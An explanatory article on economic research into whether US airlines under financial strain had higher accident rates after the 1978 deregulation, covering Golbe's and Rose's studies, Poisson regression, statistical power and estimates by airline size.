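# Airline financial distress and accident rates after US deregulation

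## Airlines, accidents and money after the 1978 deregulation

Since 1978, when the United States let airlines set their own fares and choose their own routes, economists have asked whether airlines that are short of money have more accidents. Passengers cannot see how well an airline maintains its aircraft or trains its pilots, so a carrier under financial pressure could spend less on both for some time before anyone outside noticed. Researchers have tested for a link by comparing airlines' financial accounts with their accident records, in some cases going back to the 1950s.

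Several studies have found a modest link between airlines' finances and their accident rates. The economist Nancy Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, found that a markedly worse year for profits was followed by an accident rate some 7 percent higher the next year, mainly at the smaller of the big scheduled airlines. Savage's review of the field, *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, describes Canadian research that found the reverse, with small carriers having more accidents when their profit margins were higher. According to Brigham Young University, the researcher Madsen studied the records of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their profits had moved far from their recent level, in either direction.

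### What the 1978 Act changed

Before the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board, a federal agency, decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. McKenzie (1991), in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, notes that in the decades before the Act the Board approved no new large long-distance carriers, then called trunk airlines. It also regularly helped airlines in financial trouble, so bankruptcy became a real threat only once the Board had gone. The Act phased out the Board's controls, and the Board closed in 1985. New companies entered quickly. Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, count 60 large jet airlines in 1978 and 148 in 1985.

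Deregulation left the safety rules unchanged. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to certify, inspect and fine airlines, while the Department of Transportation took over judging whether new carriers were financially fit to fly. Critics still expected safety to suffer. *Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (Rose, 1987) quotes as typical the writer Frederick Thayer's view that competition "forces many if not all companies to cheat and cut corners".

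McKenzie, who defended deregulation in a magazine of the free-market Cato Institute, gives a careful version of the critics' reasoning. Suppose that under the Board airlines kept to a higher standard than the FAA required, which they could afford because no rival could undercut them on price. Once fares were free, a competitor could sell cheaper tickets by using less experienced pilots or keeping older aircraft in service. The others would then have to give up some of their safety margin above the legal minimum to compete, even if no airline broke a rule. Airlines' spending and hiring provided some evidence of this. Moses and Savage cite the Flight Safety Foundation, an international safety body, which reported that pilots had on average considerably less experience than before, and a survey by the pilots' union in which members described more postponed repairs. The union had its own quarrels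 with the airlines, but Moses and Savage thought the evidence too serious to dismiss.

Accident rates, however, kept falling. Moses and Savage estimated that the accident rate of the large jet airlines was 36 percent lower in 1979–87 than in 1970–78. Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, extended the comparison to 1990 and found no break in the long downward trend, although rates in the last four years were slightly above it. These findings are reassuring about deregulation as a whole but provide little evidence about poor airlines. Better jets, radar and flight simulators made nearly every carrier safer in those decades, and the improving average could easily have hidden a widening gap between richer and poorer airlines. To look for such a gap, researchers had to compare individual companies.

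### The terms, and one airline's accounts

An accident, in this literature, is an event in the operation of an aircraft that kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft. An incident is a hazardous event that falls short of an accident, such as two aircraft passing too close in the air or one straying onto a runway in use. Some researchers add the two together, and the total is called mishaps here. The accident rate is the number of accidents per million departures. Researchers divide by departures because most accidents happen during take-off or landing, so the number of flights matters more than the miles flown. The airlines Rose studied had 87 incidents and about three accidents per million departures in the early 1980s.

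Incidents would be easier to study than accidents because they are much more common, but they are also much easier to hide, and the counts depend on people choosing to report them. McKenzie gives the example of near misses, which pilots could report with immunity from penalties from 1968 to 1971. Reports rose from 559 in 1965 to 2,230 in 1968, then fell from 1,350 in 1971 to 231 in 1972, after the immunity ended. The number of actual near misses surely did not fall that much in a year.

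An airline's operating margin is one minus its operating expenses divided by its operating revenues. A hypothetical airline that earns $500 million a year from tickets and freight and spends $475 million on fuel, wages, maintenance and aircraft depreciation has a margin of 1 − 475/500, or 5 percent. If it makes 200,000 departures in a year and has one accident, its accident rate is 5 per million departures. If it has no accidents the next year, the rate falls to zero, although its safety may not have changed.

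The operating margin leaves out interest. If the airline owes $400 million at 10 percent, its $40 million in interest turns an operating profit of $25 million into a pre-tax loss of $15 million, though its margin still looks respectable. A bond rating takes account of the debt. It is a rating agency's letter grade for how likely a company is to repay what it borrows, from AAA at the top to D for a company that has stopped paying. This airline would have a poor rating and so would pay more to borrow. It is also in financial distress, meaning that it struggles to pay what it owes, whether or not it has filed for bankruptcy. If it does file, it will probably use Chapter 11, the US procedure that lets a company keep operating while it renegotiates its debts. The safety of airlines in Chapter 11 is a question because they keep flying.

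### Why a shortage of money might matter

The simplest reason financial distress might make an airline less safe is that safety costs money. Rose notes that an airline can buy more frequent maintenance, newer aircraft, more experienced crews and longer training. A profitable carrier can pay for these out of its earnings. An unprofitable one would have to borrow, and lenders have no good way to tell whether a new simulator will ever earn back its price. The airline's managers may therefore postpone spending that they themselves think is worthwhile. Economists call this a financing constraint, and it doesn't require bad faith. Postponing is also easier because, as Savage points out, the savings are immediate while crashes come later and at random. Even a very careless airline may go several years without a visibly worse record.

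A less innocent reason comes from limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, however great the damage. Savage writes the expected safety cost of a flight as

ESC(S) = e(S) + (1 − S) × D

Here S is the probability that the flight ends without a crash, e(S) is what the airline spends on prevention to reach that probability, and D is what a crash costs the airline. Prevention gets more expensive as S approaches one. The sum of prevention spending and expected crash costs is lowest where the cost of a further unit of safety, e′(S), equals D. A sensible airline would never choose a lower S, because spending more on prevention would save it money overall.

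That reasoning assumes that the airline's owners bear the whole of D. If their shares are worth only W, and W is less than D, they can lose at most W, so they would spend on safety only until e′(S) equals W, which leaves the airline less safe. The example airline's shares are worth $30 million, and a crash would cost it $100 million beyond what its insurers pay. Dropping some inspections would save $1 million and add two percentage points to the chance of a crash this year, an unrealistically large effect chosen for easy arithmetic. Owners who had to pay the full $100 million would expect to lose $2 million by dropping the inspections, so they would keep them. These shareholders expect to lose only 2 percent of $30 million, or $600,000, so they gain by dropping them, and the rest of the loss falls on creditors and victims.

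Economists who have studied this argument do not think it settles the matter. Rose observes that if bankruptcy itself is expensive, owners will avoid gambles that make it more likely. She adds that failing airlines tend to sell themselves to a competitor rather than close, and a buyer will pay less for an airline that has recently had a crash. Owners who hope to sell therefore have a reason to keep their airline safe even as it fails.

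Reputation is the remaining link between finances and safety, and probably the weakest. An airline with a good reputation can fill more seats or charge a little more for years. Owners who doubt that the company will survive two years value those future earnings less, so they may sacrifice its reputation for cash now. But Rose notes that the formal models of reputation do not include poor finances. In one of these models, by the economist Carl Shapiro, firms may deliberately offer more quality than they need to in order to build a reputation. A struggling airline could do the same, because it is least able to survive losing passengers.

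### Who would punish an unsafe airline

However, several groups, most obviously insurers, have good reasons to watch an airline's safety. If insurers charge riskier carriers more, an airline that cuts maintenance may lose the savings to higher premiums. Moses and Savage doubt that it works so neatly, because insurers usually set premiums by the record of the whole industry. Rose's review of the research cites work by Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney, who found that after a crash caused by pilot error, an airline's extra liability premiums over the next five years add up to about 90 percent of its previous annual premium. That is a real penalty, but an airline that has quietly shortened its training pays nothing extra until it has a crash.

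Pilots and flight attendants know more than insurers and are on board every day. They can refuse an aircraft, complain, or ask for higher pay to accept the risk. How hard they push depends on what other jobs they could get. Rose points out that staff who earn more than they could elsewhere may put up with worse conditions to keep the job. Crews at an old, well-paying airline in financial trouble are likely to be in that position.

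FAA inspectors are not paid by the airlines they inspect, and the rules they enforce set the same minimum for rich and poor carriers. If every airline were held exactly to that minimum, finances would make no difference to safety. After 1978, there were too few inspectors to enforce the rules that strictly. Moses and Savage cite a calculation that the number of inspectors per airline fell from 4 in 1978 to 1.5 in 1985. They also cite an FAA admission that routine inspections mostly went undone while its staff dealt with the rush of new carriers. Staffing began to recover in 1984, and large audits that year led to heavy fines for some well-known airlines.

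Passengers can also respond to a crash by switching airlines. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, tried to measure whether they do. They reasoned that insurance pays most of the direct costs of a crash, but airlines can't insure against losing customers, so any discipline should come from that loss. They examined the airline's traffic and its share price, which should fall by the amount investors expect the crash to cost in future profits.

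Their sample contained 74 fatal accidents between 1962 and 1985. For the 62 with passengers on board, the airline's shares fell by about 1.3 percent on the first trading day and 1.5 percent over two days, an average loss of about $12 million in 1990 dollars. Passenger traffic hardly changed after crashes in the regulated years. For 13 crashes between 1978 and 1985, they estimated a loss equal to 10 to 15 percent of one month's passengers, most of it in the first two months, though this estimate is only marginally distinguishable from zero.

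The lost traffic implies lost revenue of more than $100 million per crash, far more than the fall in share value, and Rose doubts that the savings from carrying fewer people can explain the difference. Moses and Savage take smaller figures from another version of the same research, but the mismatch is similar, with a $4.5 million fall in share value against about $40 million of lost demand.

A share loss of about 1 percent is a weak deterrent. The airlines in Rose's sample averaged 0.165 fatal accidents a year each. At $12 million a crash, a cut in safety spending that doubled an airline's fatal accident rate would cost its shareholders an expected $2 million or so a year, and they would be better off if the cut saved more than that. This estimate is rough, since it combines averages from different samples, but it agrees with Borenstein and Zimmerman, who judged the losses "quite small relative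 to the total social cost of the accident". In *Market forces and airline safety*, Scheraga and Ornstein found large movements in airline shares after accidents and attributed them to short-term trading, which gives managers no direct reason to improve safety.

Rose cautions that small reactions to individual crashes are hard to interpret, because they would appear whether or not people were paying attention to safety. Passengers already know that flying carries some risk, so a single crash may tell them nothing new about the airline and give them no reason to leave it. They might still desert in large numbers an airline they found had lowered its standards, and fear of that could be enough to keep airlines honest. Mitchell and Maloney's results are slight evidence that investors pay attention. Shares fell about 2.3 percent in the two days after 34 crashes caused by pilot error, roughly twice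 as much as after 22 crashes for which the carrier was not to blame. But the estimate for the second group is so imprecise that the two reactions may have been the same.

So an airline short of money can probably economise somewhat on safety without prompt punishment. Only airlines' records can show whether they do.

### How researchers look for a link

Accident records are hard to analyze because accidents are so rare. The airlines Rose studied averaged 1.35 a year, counting fatal and non-fatal ones together. An ordinary regression, which fits a straight line through the data, can predict fewer than zero accidents for a safe carrier, and it handles counts of none, one or two badly. Most researchers since the late 1980s have used Poisson regression, a method for explaining counts of rare events. It assumes that each flight by a given airline in a given year has the same tiny chance of an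 accident. The Poisson distribution then gives the probability of each possible count. Luck alone makes these counts vary a good deal. An airline that should expect 1.35 accidents a year will have none in about 26 years out of 100, one in 35, two in 24, and three or more in 15.

The regression ties the expected number to the airline's circumstances:

expected accidents = departures × exp(a + b × last year's operating margin + other terms)

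The exponential function, exp, gives the accident rate per departure and cannot fall below zero. This rate is multiplied by departures because an airline with twice the flights has twice the exposure. The other terms represent factors that affect risk regardless of the airline's finances, such as average flight length, the airline's accumulated experience, the share of its flights that are international, and the year, since aviation as a whole was getting safer. The researcher then finds the values of a, b and the rest that make the observed accidents most probable.

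If b is −1, which is close to Rose's estimate for all her airlines together, each percentage point lost from the margin raises the accident rate by about 1 percent. At a typical rate of three accidents per million departures, the example airline should expect 0.6 accidents a year. If its margin fell from 5 percent to minus 5 percent, that number would be multiplied by exp(0.1), a rise of 10.5 percent, to 0.66, or one additional accident in about sixteen years. Nobody could detect an effect this small in the history of one airline, and it takes data on dozens of carriers over decades to have much chance of finding it. The method also assumes that accident counts vary no more than the Poisson distribution allows. If they vary more, the results look more certain than they are. Rose checked her data for this and found only a slight carry-over from one year to the next.

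The formula uses the previous year's profit margin for two reasons. First, a crash costs an airline money in the year it happens, through repairs, claims, higher premiums and lost passengers, so comparing profits and accidents in the same year would show a link even if money had no influence on safety. Second, cuts to a training budget take time to affect how well pilots fly. Using the previous year's margin only partly solves the first problem, because an airline with lasting safety problems may also have had a costly accident in the previous year, which would have lowered that year's profits.

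Losses and accidents may also share a cause. An airline in Alaska may earn thin margins and fly in dangerous weather, and a badly run company may both lose money and neglect its aircraft. Researchers address this with carrier fixed effects, which compare each airline with its own average instead of with other airlines. They test whether an airline has more accidents than usual after a year in which it earned less than usual. This removes the effect of anything constant about the company, such as its climate or habitual competence. It also discards much of the data, because an airline adds nothing to the estimate if it had no accidents in the whole period or if its profits never varied. The method does not help when the company itself changes, for instance when new managers neglect both the finances and the maintenance.

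## Early studies of regulated airlines that found no link

The first economists to test for a link between airlines' financial distress and their accident rates found none. They used records of the large trunk airlines' domestic flights from the years when the Civil Aeronautics Board still set fares. Their results remained influential for years. A decade after deregulation, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the research and reported in *Aviation Safety* (1988) that as many studies had found no relationship as had found at least a weak one.

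### Golbe's eleven airlines

The main academic study from this group is *Safety and Profits in the Airline Industry* (1986) by Devra Golbe, an economist at Rutgers University. She tested whether the more profitable of 11 domestic trunk airlines had fewer accidents in two periods, 1963–66 and 1967–70. Rose reports that they had slightly more, but the relation was statistically insignificant, so luck alone could easily have produced it.

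Golbe also studied the industry as a whole from 1952 to 1972, allowing for the number of departures and the general state of the economy, since airlines earn more and fly more in a boom. More profitable years tended to have higher accident rates, but the link was again insignificant. Groff (2008), in *Oversight of Air Carriers Experiencing Financial Difficulty*, summarized her work for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates accidents. He wrote that she found no relationship, and that in some cases higher profits went along with more accidents.

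She measured safety by the number of accidents and took the square root of that number before running the regression. An airline's accident count typically differs from the expected number by about one when that number is one a year, and by about three when it is nine. Raw counts therefore violate ordinary regression's assumption that the scatter is the same for every observation. The square root of a Poisson count has nearly the same scatter whatever the size of the airline, except when the expected number is very small. Rose points out the small drawback that this method, unlike the exponential formula, does not stop predicted accidents from falling below zero.

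Because accidents might also lower profits, Golbe then tested whether she could treat profits as exogenous, meaning unaffected by accidents. She found no grounds in her data for rejecting that assumption, and Rose later cited the result to support treating past profits as exogenous in her own study.

The test assumes that accidents do not affect profits unless there is strong evidence that they do, and a sample of eleven airlines rarely provides strong evidence. The result therefore does not show that accidents leave profits unchanged. Even if accidents did reduce profits, that would not explain why Golbe found no link. Crashes that cost airlines money would make the unprofitable ones look more dangerous than they were, so ignoring this effect should have made her more likely to find a link.

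The estimates leaned towards more accidents at profitable airlines. Groff's explanation is that money spent on safety counts as an expense. If the example airline spends another $5 million on pilot training, its operating margin falls from 5 percent to 4 percent, and if the training works it will also have fewer accidents. Among airlines that differ in this way, the less profitable ones are safer. A shortage of money could still be making other airlines in the same sample less safe, and the two effects would partly cancel out. Profits can also rise because an airline flies more, which exposes it to more risk, but counting accidents per departure mostly corrects for this.

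### Maintenance spending and complaints

David Graham and Marianne Bowes compared airlines' financial condition with their accident rates, maintenance spending and service complaints in *Do Finances Influence Airline Safety, Maintenance, and Services?* (1979), a report for the Civil Aeronautics Board. They found little support for the idea that lower profits made airlines less safe. According to GAO, they also found no relationship between finances and maintenance spending. In 1986, Department of Transportation staff updated the maintenance analysis with figures for 1976 to 1984, mostly years after deregulation, and again found no relationship.

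Maintenance spending is easier to study than accidents, because accidents are rare but an airline has a maintenance bill every year. If struggling airlines were cutting maintenance by a tenth, a researcher should be able to see the cuts in far fewer years of data than the resulting accidents. Studying maintenance also directly tests a step in the argument, since cutting it is one of the main ways a struggling airline is supposed to become dangerous.

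Maintenance spending is a poor guide to the condition of an airline's aircraft. GAO notes that airlines differ in mechanics' pay, accounting practices and fleet age, and that newer aircraft need less work. In her 1987 paper, Rose divided airlines into high and low spenders on maintenance per mile flown and compared their accident rates in six periods between 1955 and 1983. In five of the six, the low spenders had significantly lower accident rates, between half and two-thirds those of the high spenders. Rose suspected that at least part of this pattern arose because international airlines spent heavily and also had more accidents, and that the age of the aircraft perhaps contributed too.

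An airline that cannot afford new aircraft may spend more on maintenance to keep its old ones flying, while another poor airline may spend less because it is postponing repairs. A sample that includes both may show no relation between finances and maintenance spending, even if both airlines' aircraft are in worse condition than a rich competitor's. Service complaints are even less useful, because they concern things passengers notice, and the worry is that poor airlines will economize where passengers cannot see.

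### The case for believing these results

There is still a good case that finances made no difference to the safety of regulated airlines. Golbe found no significant link between finances and accidents, either across airlines or across years, and her estimates pointed toward fewer accidents when finances were weaker. In separate work, Graham and Bowes did not find the maintenance cuts that the theory predicts. Rose repeated the industry-wide comparison for 1956 to 1984 and also found that lower margins went with slightly fewer accidents, but her estimate was also insignificant.

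A regulated airline could plausibly stay safe through a bad year. While the Board fixed fares and helped airlines in trouble, a loss seldom threatened the company's survival, so owners had little reason to take risks with safety and lenders had less reason to refuse money for a new simulator. If this explanation is right, the early studies were correct about the airlines they examined but are weak evidence about the airlines of the 1980s, which could go bankrupt and often did.

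The problem with this explanation is that a link did appear in some regulated years. In her 1987 paper, Rose also ran a regression on individual airlines and split the years into three periods. In 1955–64, when the Board was fully in control, less profitable airlines had significantly more accidents. In 1965–74 the estimated effect was close to zero, though very imprecise, and in 1975–82 it was large again but not significant. Most of Golbe's years for individual airlines fall in the middle period. The link may have disappeared for a decade, but it would be hard to say why. It is at least as likely that ten years of accidents at a couple of dozen airlines are too few to measure the effect reliably.

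### How many accidents a comparison needs

We can use a simple case to estimate how few accidents are too few to detect a link. Suppose a researcher sorts airlines into a poorer and a richer group that make the same number of flights, and the richer group's true accident rate is 10 percent lower. If the poorer group should expect N accidents, the richer group should expect 0.9N, a difference of 0.1N.

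The observed gap will differ from this because of luck. The variance of a Poisson count, which measures its scatter, equals the expected count, and the variances of independent counts add. The variance of the gap is therefore N + 0.9N = 1.9N, and its standard error, the typical size of the error due to luck, is √(1.9N).

Researchers usually call a gap significant at the 5 percent level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because luck alone would produce one that large only about one time in twenty. But if the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed one would fall short about half the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap, which is the usual target and which statisticians call 80 percent power, the true gap has to be larger by another 0.84 standard errors. That makes 2.8 in all:

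0.1N = 2.8 × √(1.9N)

N = 2.8² × 1.9 / 0.1² ≈ 1,490

The comparison therefore requires about 1,500 expected accidents in the poorer group and nearly as many in the richer one, or about 2,800 in total. Rose's later study of 35 airlines over 30 years has 726 airline-years averaging 1.348 accidents each, or about 980 accidents. If she had simply divided that sample into two equal groups, a real 10 percent difference would have been statistically significant less than 40 percent of the time.

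Golbe had much less data. Eleven airlines over the eight years from 1963 to 1970 make 88 airline-years. Trunk airlines were large and accidents were more common in the 1960s, so a generous guess is three accidents per airline per year, more than twice the average in Rose's sample. That gives 264 accidents. With a true difference of 10 percent, the expected gap between the richer and poorer halves would be about 14 accidents, with a standard error of about 16. A study of that size would find a significant difference only about one time in seven. About one time in five, the richer airlines would appear to have more accidents even though they were safer. Golbe's small positive estimates are therefore unsurprising even if richer airlines were in fact safer.

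These figures are rough, and a regression would use each airline's actual profits instead of sorting airlines into halves. That gets somewhat more information out of the same accidents, but allowing for differences in airlines' routes, weather and flight lengths uses up some of it. The gain does not come near to making up for a sample about a tenth of the size required.

Looking at one airline at a time does not help much either. Among the large airlines in Rose's sample, World Airlines had the highest accident rate in 1981–85, at more than 51 per million departures, while the next highest was 12.5. World had few flights and only two accidents, so one fewer accident would have halved its rate. GAO concluded for the same reason that accident rates could not show which of several similar airlines was safer.

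### What a null result can rule out

When a test finds no significant difference, the data are consistent with zero difference, but they may also be consistent with other values. If Golbe's hypothetical 264 accidents had been split equally between the two groups, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from the poorer airlines having 21 percent fewer accidents than the richer ones to their having 27 percent more. That range includes zero, but it also includes an effect of the size Rose later estimated. To conclude that there was no link, a researcher would need a range so narrow that every value in it was too small to matter.

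By the same calculation, if the poorer trunk airlines had been twice as dangerous as the richer ones, the split would have been about 176 to 88. That gap is more than five standard errors, and a study of that size would almost certainly have detected it. So money problems probably did not have a dramatic effect on the safety of the big regulated airlines, though a difference of 10 or even 20 percent could have gone unnoticed.

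When Rose split her data into ten-year periods from before and after deregulation, less profitable airlines still had more accidents in each period, but the standard errors doubled and the results became inconclusive. She suggested that earlier researchers might have missed the relationship because their samples were small.

The choice of airlines probably also made a link harder to find. Trunk airlines were the largest in the country, with the best access to loans and, Rose suggests, perhaps the closest attention from federal inspectors, so their finances would be expected to affect safety least. The NTSB studied air taxis, the small operators that fly on demand, in 1972. Groff quotes its view that the finances of air taxis and commuter airlines, unlike those of the regulated airlines, were "very closely related" to how safely they operated. Golbe's sample included no air taxis or commuter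 airlines.

GAO's count of studies on each side is therefore misleading. GAO listed Golbe's study among those that found no relationship, but given the figures above, her study would probably have found none even if one existed.

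## Rose's study of 35 airlines, 1957 to 1986

The early studies covered too few accidents to detect a modest link between financial distress and accident rates, so Rose collected data on many more for her 1990 study. She followed 35 airlines from 1957 to 1986 and counted accidents on both domestic and international flights. Many later researchers have built on her method. Her finding that the link is strongest among smaller airlines is the best known in the field.

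### The airlines in the sample

All 35 were scheduled passenger airlines, and most flew under Part 121, the main federal safety rules for large scheduled carriers. They ranged from large airlines such as United and American to the airlines of Alaska, Hawaii and the US territories. Many flew for only part of the period, so the sample has 726 airline-years rather than 1,050. Eleven left the industry before 1986, mostly through mergers and takeovers, and nine began scheduled interstate flights only after 1978.

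Rose left out air taxis and commuter, charter and cargo airlines because she lacked data on them and their operations were too different to compare. This excluded the small operators whose safety the NTSB had thought depended most on their finances. The sample probably also has few airlines close to collapse, because an airline whose worst losses came in its last year before a merger had no following year in which to count its accidents.

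### The equation

Her equation is a fuller version of the Poisson formula given earlier:

expected accidents = departures × exp(y + b × M + c × L + d × E + f × I + g × A)

M is the previous year's operating margin, and b is the number Rose wanted to estimate. A negative b means an airline tends to have more accidents after a less profitable year.

The year term, y, takes a different value each year and captures changes that affected all airlines at once, such as better radar or more crowded skies. Its values did not rise after 1978 or after the air traffic controllers' strike of 1981. When Rose replaced the year terms with a smooth trend, she found that the accident rate fell by about 7 percent a year. The year terms also remove the effect of a recession that cuts every airline's profits together, so the estimate of b depends on how airlines' finances differed within the same year. It can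 be negative even if the industry's total accidents show no link to its total profits.

L is the average flight length in thousands of miles. Longer flights leave more time for something to go wrong, and an average 350 miles longer was associated with an accident rate about 28 percent higher. E is experience, measured as the billions of miles an airline had flown since 1954, and is included in case airlines become safer with practice. The estimate was consistent with this but too imprecise to rely on. I is the share of departures that were international, and Rose found that foreign flights carried about 35 percent more risk. A is one for Alaskan airlines and zero for all others. Alaskan airlines had about three and a half times the accident rate of comparable airlines elsewhere, and including A keeps that difference from distorting b.

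Rose had no good data on maintenance, pilot training or the age of the aircraft, so the equation leaves them out and relates last year's margin directly to this year's accidents. A negative b therefore does not show whether an airline in trouble postponed repairs, hired less experienced pilots or kept old aircraft flying. Rose also tried margins from earlier years and averages over several years, but she could not separate their effects, so her study does not show how long the effect of a bad year lasts.

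Operating margin is also a rough measure of how short of money an airline is. It counts depreciation as an expense, although the airline paid for the aircraft years earlier or is still paying off the loan. If $40 million of the example airline's $475 million in expenses is depreciation, its flying brought in $65 million in cash before interest, compared with an operating profit of $25 million. Rose still expected margins to rise and fall with cash and solvency, and they probably did.

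### The main estimate

For all 35 airlines, Rose estimated b at −0.969, with a standard error of 0.537. An operating margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher was associated with about 7 percent fewer accidents the next year. At the average rate for 1981–86, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures, or one fewer accident per four million departures.

The estimate is 1.8 standard errors from zero, so it is significant at the 10 percent level but narrowly misses significance at the 5 percent level. The 95 percent confidence interval for the same rise in margin runs from 14 percent fewer accidents to about 1 percent more. The result could still be due to chance, though an estimate this far from zero would be fairly unlikely if margins had no effect.

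These intervals assume that the scatter in accident counts follows a Poisson distribution. Rose tested this by estimating how fast the scatter grew with the expected count. Under a Poisson distribution, the slope on a logarithmic scale should be one. Her estimate was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.106, which is not significantly different from one and, if anything, indicates less scatter than assumed. The true standard errors are probably a little larger than those she reported because of the slight carry-over from one year to the next. Pérez-Granja, Pérez-Sánchez and Pérez-Rodríguez (2024), in *Assessing economic performance and aviation accidents*, argue that airline accident counts generally vary too much and include too many zeros for Poisson regression. Using a method that allows for both, they still found that profitable US airlines were less likely to have an accident.

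Rose ran the same equation on fatal accidents alone and found a larger effect. According to her 1991 review, a margin 5 points higher goes with about 5 percent fewer accidents of all kinds and more than 15 percent fewer fatal ones. The fatal estimate is statistically significant but less precise, because only about one accident in eight was fatal. She gave more weight to the estimate for all accidents because she thought fatal and non-fatal accidents have the same causes and differ mainly in outcome. If she was right, finances should affect both kinds about equally, and much of the gap between 5 and 15 percent is probably noise.

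### Comparing each airline with itself

The most obvious objection to the main estimate is that better managers may achieve both higher profits and better safety. Rose tested this with carrier fixed effects.

The method takes an airline's total number of accidents as given and looks at when they happened. Suppose an airline had ten accidents over two equally busy periods. In one period, the previous year's margin was always 5 percent, and in the other it was always minus 5 percent. If finances made no difference, we would expect five accidents in each period. If b were −2.78, the estimate Rose obtained this way for small airlines, we would expect 5.7 after the negative margins and 4.3 after the positive ones. Permanently careless managers would raise the airline's total but would not change how the accidents divide between the two periods.

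The estimate became larger and more precise once Rose removed differences in management. It should have moved toward zero if those differences had produced the original link. The same test counts against the explanation that some airlines can charge higher fares because they have built a reputation for safety. Such an airline would look both safer and more profitable than others every year, so comparing it with its own average would remove this effect too.

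The larger estimate also suggests that comparing airlines with each other had hidden part of the effect. Airlines that usually earned high margins were perhaps not much safer than those that usually earned low ones. That would fit Groff's point that spending more on safety lowers an airline's reported profit. Rose concluded that the results support the view that lower profits themselves cause more accidents. The test is strong evidence that permanent differences between companies don't explain the result, but changes within a company still could.

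The estimated effect of flight length was large in the main equation but almost disappeared with fixed effects. Airlines with longer routes had more accidents per departure, but an airline that lengthened its flights did not become noticeably more dangerous. Rose took this to mean that an airline's usual network matters more than yearly changes in it.

### Small, medium and large airlines

Rose then let b vary with airline size, which she measured by average departures a year. The six large airlines were American, Delta, Eastern, Trans World, United and USAir. The 15 small ones were Northeast, Air California, Air Florida, Capitol International, World, Midway, New York Air and all the Alaskan, Hawaiian and territorial airlines. The other 14 were medium-sized. The table gives her estimates of b, with standard errors in brackets.

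| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average departures a year | under 75,000 | 75,000 to 225,000 | over 225,000 |
| Accidents 1957–86, smooth time trend | −2.04 (1.19) | −0.44 (0.70) | +0.17 (0.73) |
| Accidents 1957–86, carrier fixed effects | −2.78 (0.94) | −1.80 (0.64) | −0.69 (0.58) |
| Incident reports 1981–86, carrier fixed effects | −4.19 (0.46) | −2.72 (0.16) | +0.73 (0.14) |

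In the accident data, the estimates are most negative for small airlines with every method Rose used. The estimates for medium airlines are weaker and significant only with fixed effects. For large airlines, they are close to zero without fixed effects and modestly negative with them, and none is significant.

This pattern is less certain than it looks. An estimate can be significant for small airlines and insignificant for large ones even if the true effect is the same for both, because the two estimates are imprecise. The proper test is whether the difference between them is significant. Rose compared how well her main equation fitted the accidents with and without separate terms for size. If size made no difference, chance would produce an improvement at least as large as the one she found about 23 percent of the time. With fixed effects, the gap between the estimates for small and large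 airlines is wider, about 2.1. Its standard error is about 1.1 if the two estimates are treated as independent, which leaves the gap just short of significance at the 5 percent level.

Many airlines in the small group flew in Alaska, on islands or in the territories, and several others had only recently begun scheduled interstate flights. Fixed effects control for any constant extra risk at such airlines, but they cannot show whether these airlines respond more strongly to a bad year because they are small, new or flying in those places.

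An example shows how large the effect would be at one airline. Suppose a small airline makes 50,000 departures a year and its operating margin falls from 5 percent to minus 5 percent. That is a severe fall but not a freakish one, since the small airlines in Rose's sample averaged a margin of minus 0.8 percent in 1981–86. At 3.42 accidents per million departures, the airline should expect 0.171 accidents a year, or one about every six years. Using the estimate of −2.78,

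exp(2.78 × 0.10) = 1.32

so it should now expect 32 percent more, or 0.226 a year. The difference is 0.055 accidents a year. If the airline stayed at the lower margin, it would have one extra accident about every 18 years.

Given the standard error, the rise could be as small as 10 percent, which would mean one extra accident in 60 years, or as large as 59 percent, which would mean one in 10 years. Even at the top of the range, the airline's own passengers and owners would have trouble noticing the difference. But at the middle of the range, a regulator responsible for 15 such airlines, all in the same financial trouble, should expect about four extra accidents in five years.

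### Incident reports, 1981 to 1986

Splitting the accident data at 1978 was inconclusive, so Rose turned to the FAA's incident records for 26 of the airlines from 1981 to 1986. These records are the study's clearest evidence from after deregulation, but they are also its least reliable data.

The pattern by size is much clearer for reported incidents. In her 1991 review, Rose calculated from the estimates that a margin 5 points higher went with about 20 percent fewer reported incidents at small airlines and 10 to 12 percent fewer at medium ones. At large airlines, higher margins went with more reported incidents. If the effect were the same for all three sizes, differences this large would occur by chance only about one time in 240.

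The standard errors in the incident results are probably too small. Rose also added interest coverage, which is earnings before interest and tax divided by interest payments, to the equation. Each of her three estimates for it, one for each size of airline, is more than three times its standard error, which would normally make chance a very unlikely explanation. But when she compared how well the equation fitted with and without all three, she could not reject the possibility that they were all zero. The two kinds of test should roughly agree. The finding that airlines of different sizes behave differently comes from the comparison of fit, so it still holds, but it is less certain than the standard errors in the table imply.

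Reporting is a more serious problem, because the records mix incidents that airlines reported themselves with others that the FAA recorded. Rose's estimates imply that international flights had only 1 to 5 percent as many incidents as comparable domestic ones, which is hard to believe because her accident data showed international flights to be more dangerous. She thought poor reporting outside US airspace probably explained at least part of the difference. New air traffic control software that automatically recorded aircraft flying too close together also seems to have raised the number of reported near misses in the mid-1980s, though the year terms account for such changes if they affected all airlines alike.

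Rose argued that bad reporting would probably weaken her result for small and medium airlines. If airlines under financial pressure hide more of their incidents, their bad years will look safer than they were, and the true link is stronger than the estimate. The same bias could explain the odd result for large airlines, which may have filed incident reports more conscientiously in good years. But reporting could also have exaggerated the link for small airlines if FAA staff watched them more closely when they were losing money and so recorded more incidents.

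Some results for the other financial measures are hard to explain. Small airlines with better interest coverage had more reported incidents, other things equal, although better coverage should mean they were less short of money. Adding interest coverage to the equation also doubled the estimate for operating margin at small airlines, from −4.19 to −8.35. The two results are probably connected, because coverage and margin both depend on operating profit and tend to rise together. If a small airline's margin and coverage both rise by one standard deviation, the equation with both measures predicts about 26 percent fewer incidents. The equation with margin alone predicts about 28 percent fewer, so the larger margin estimate does not indicate a stronger effect.

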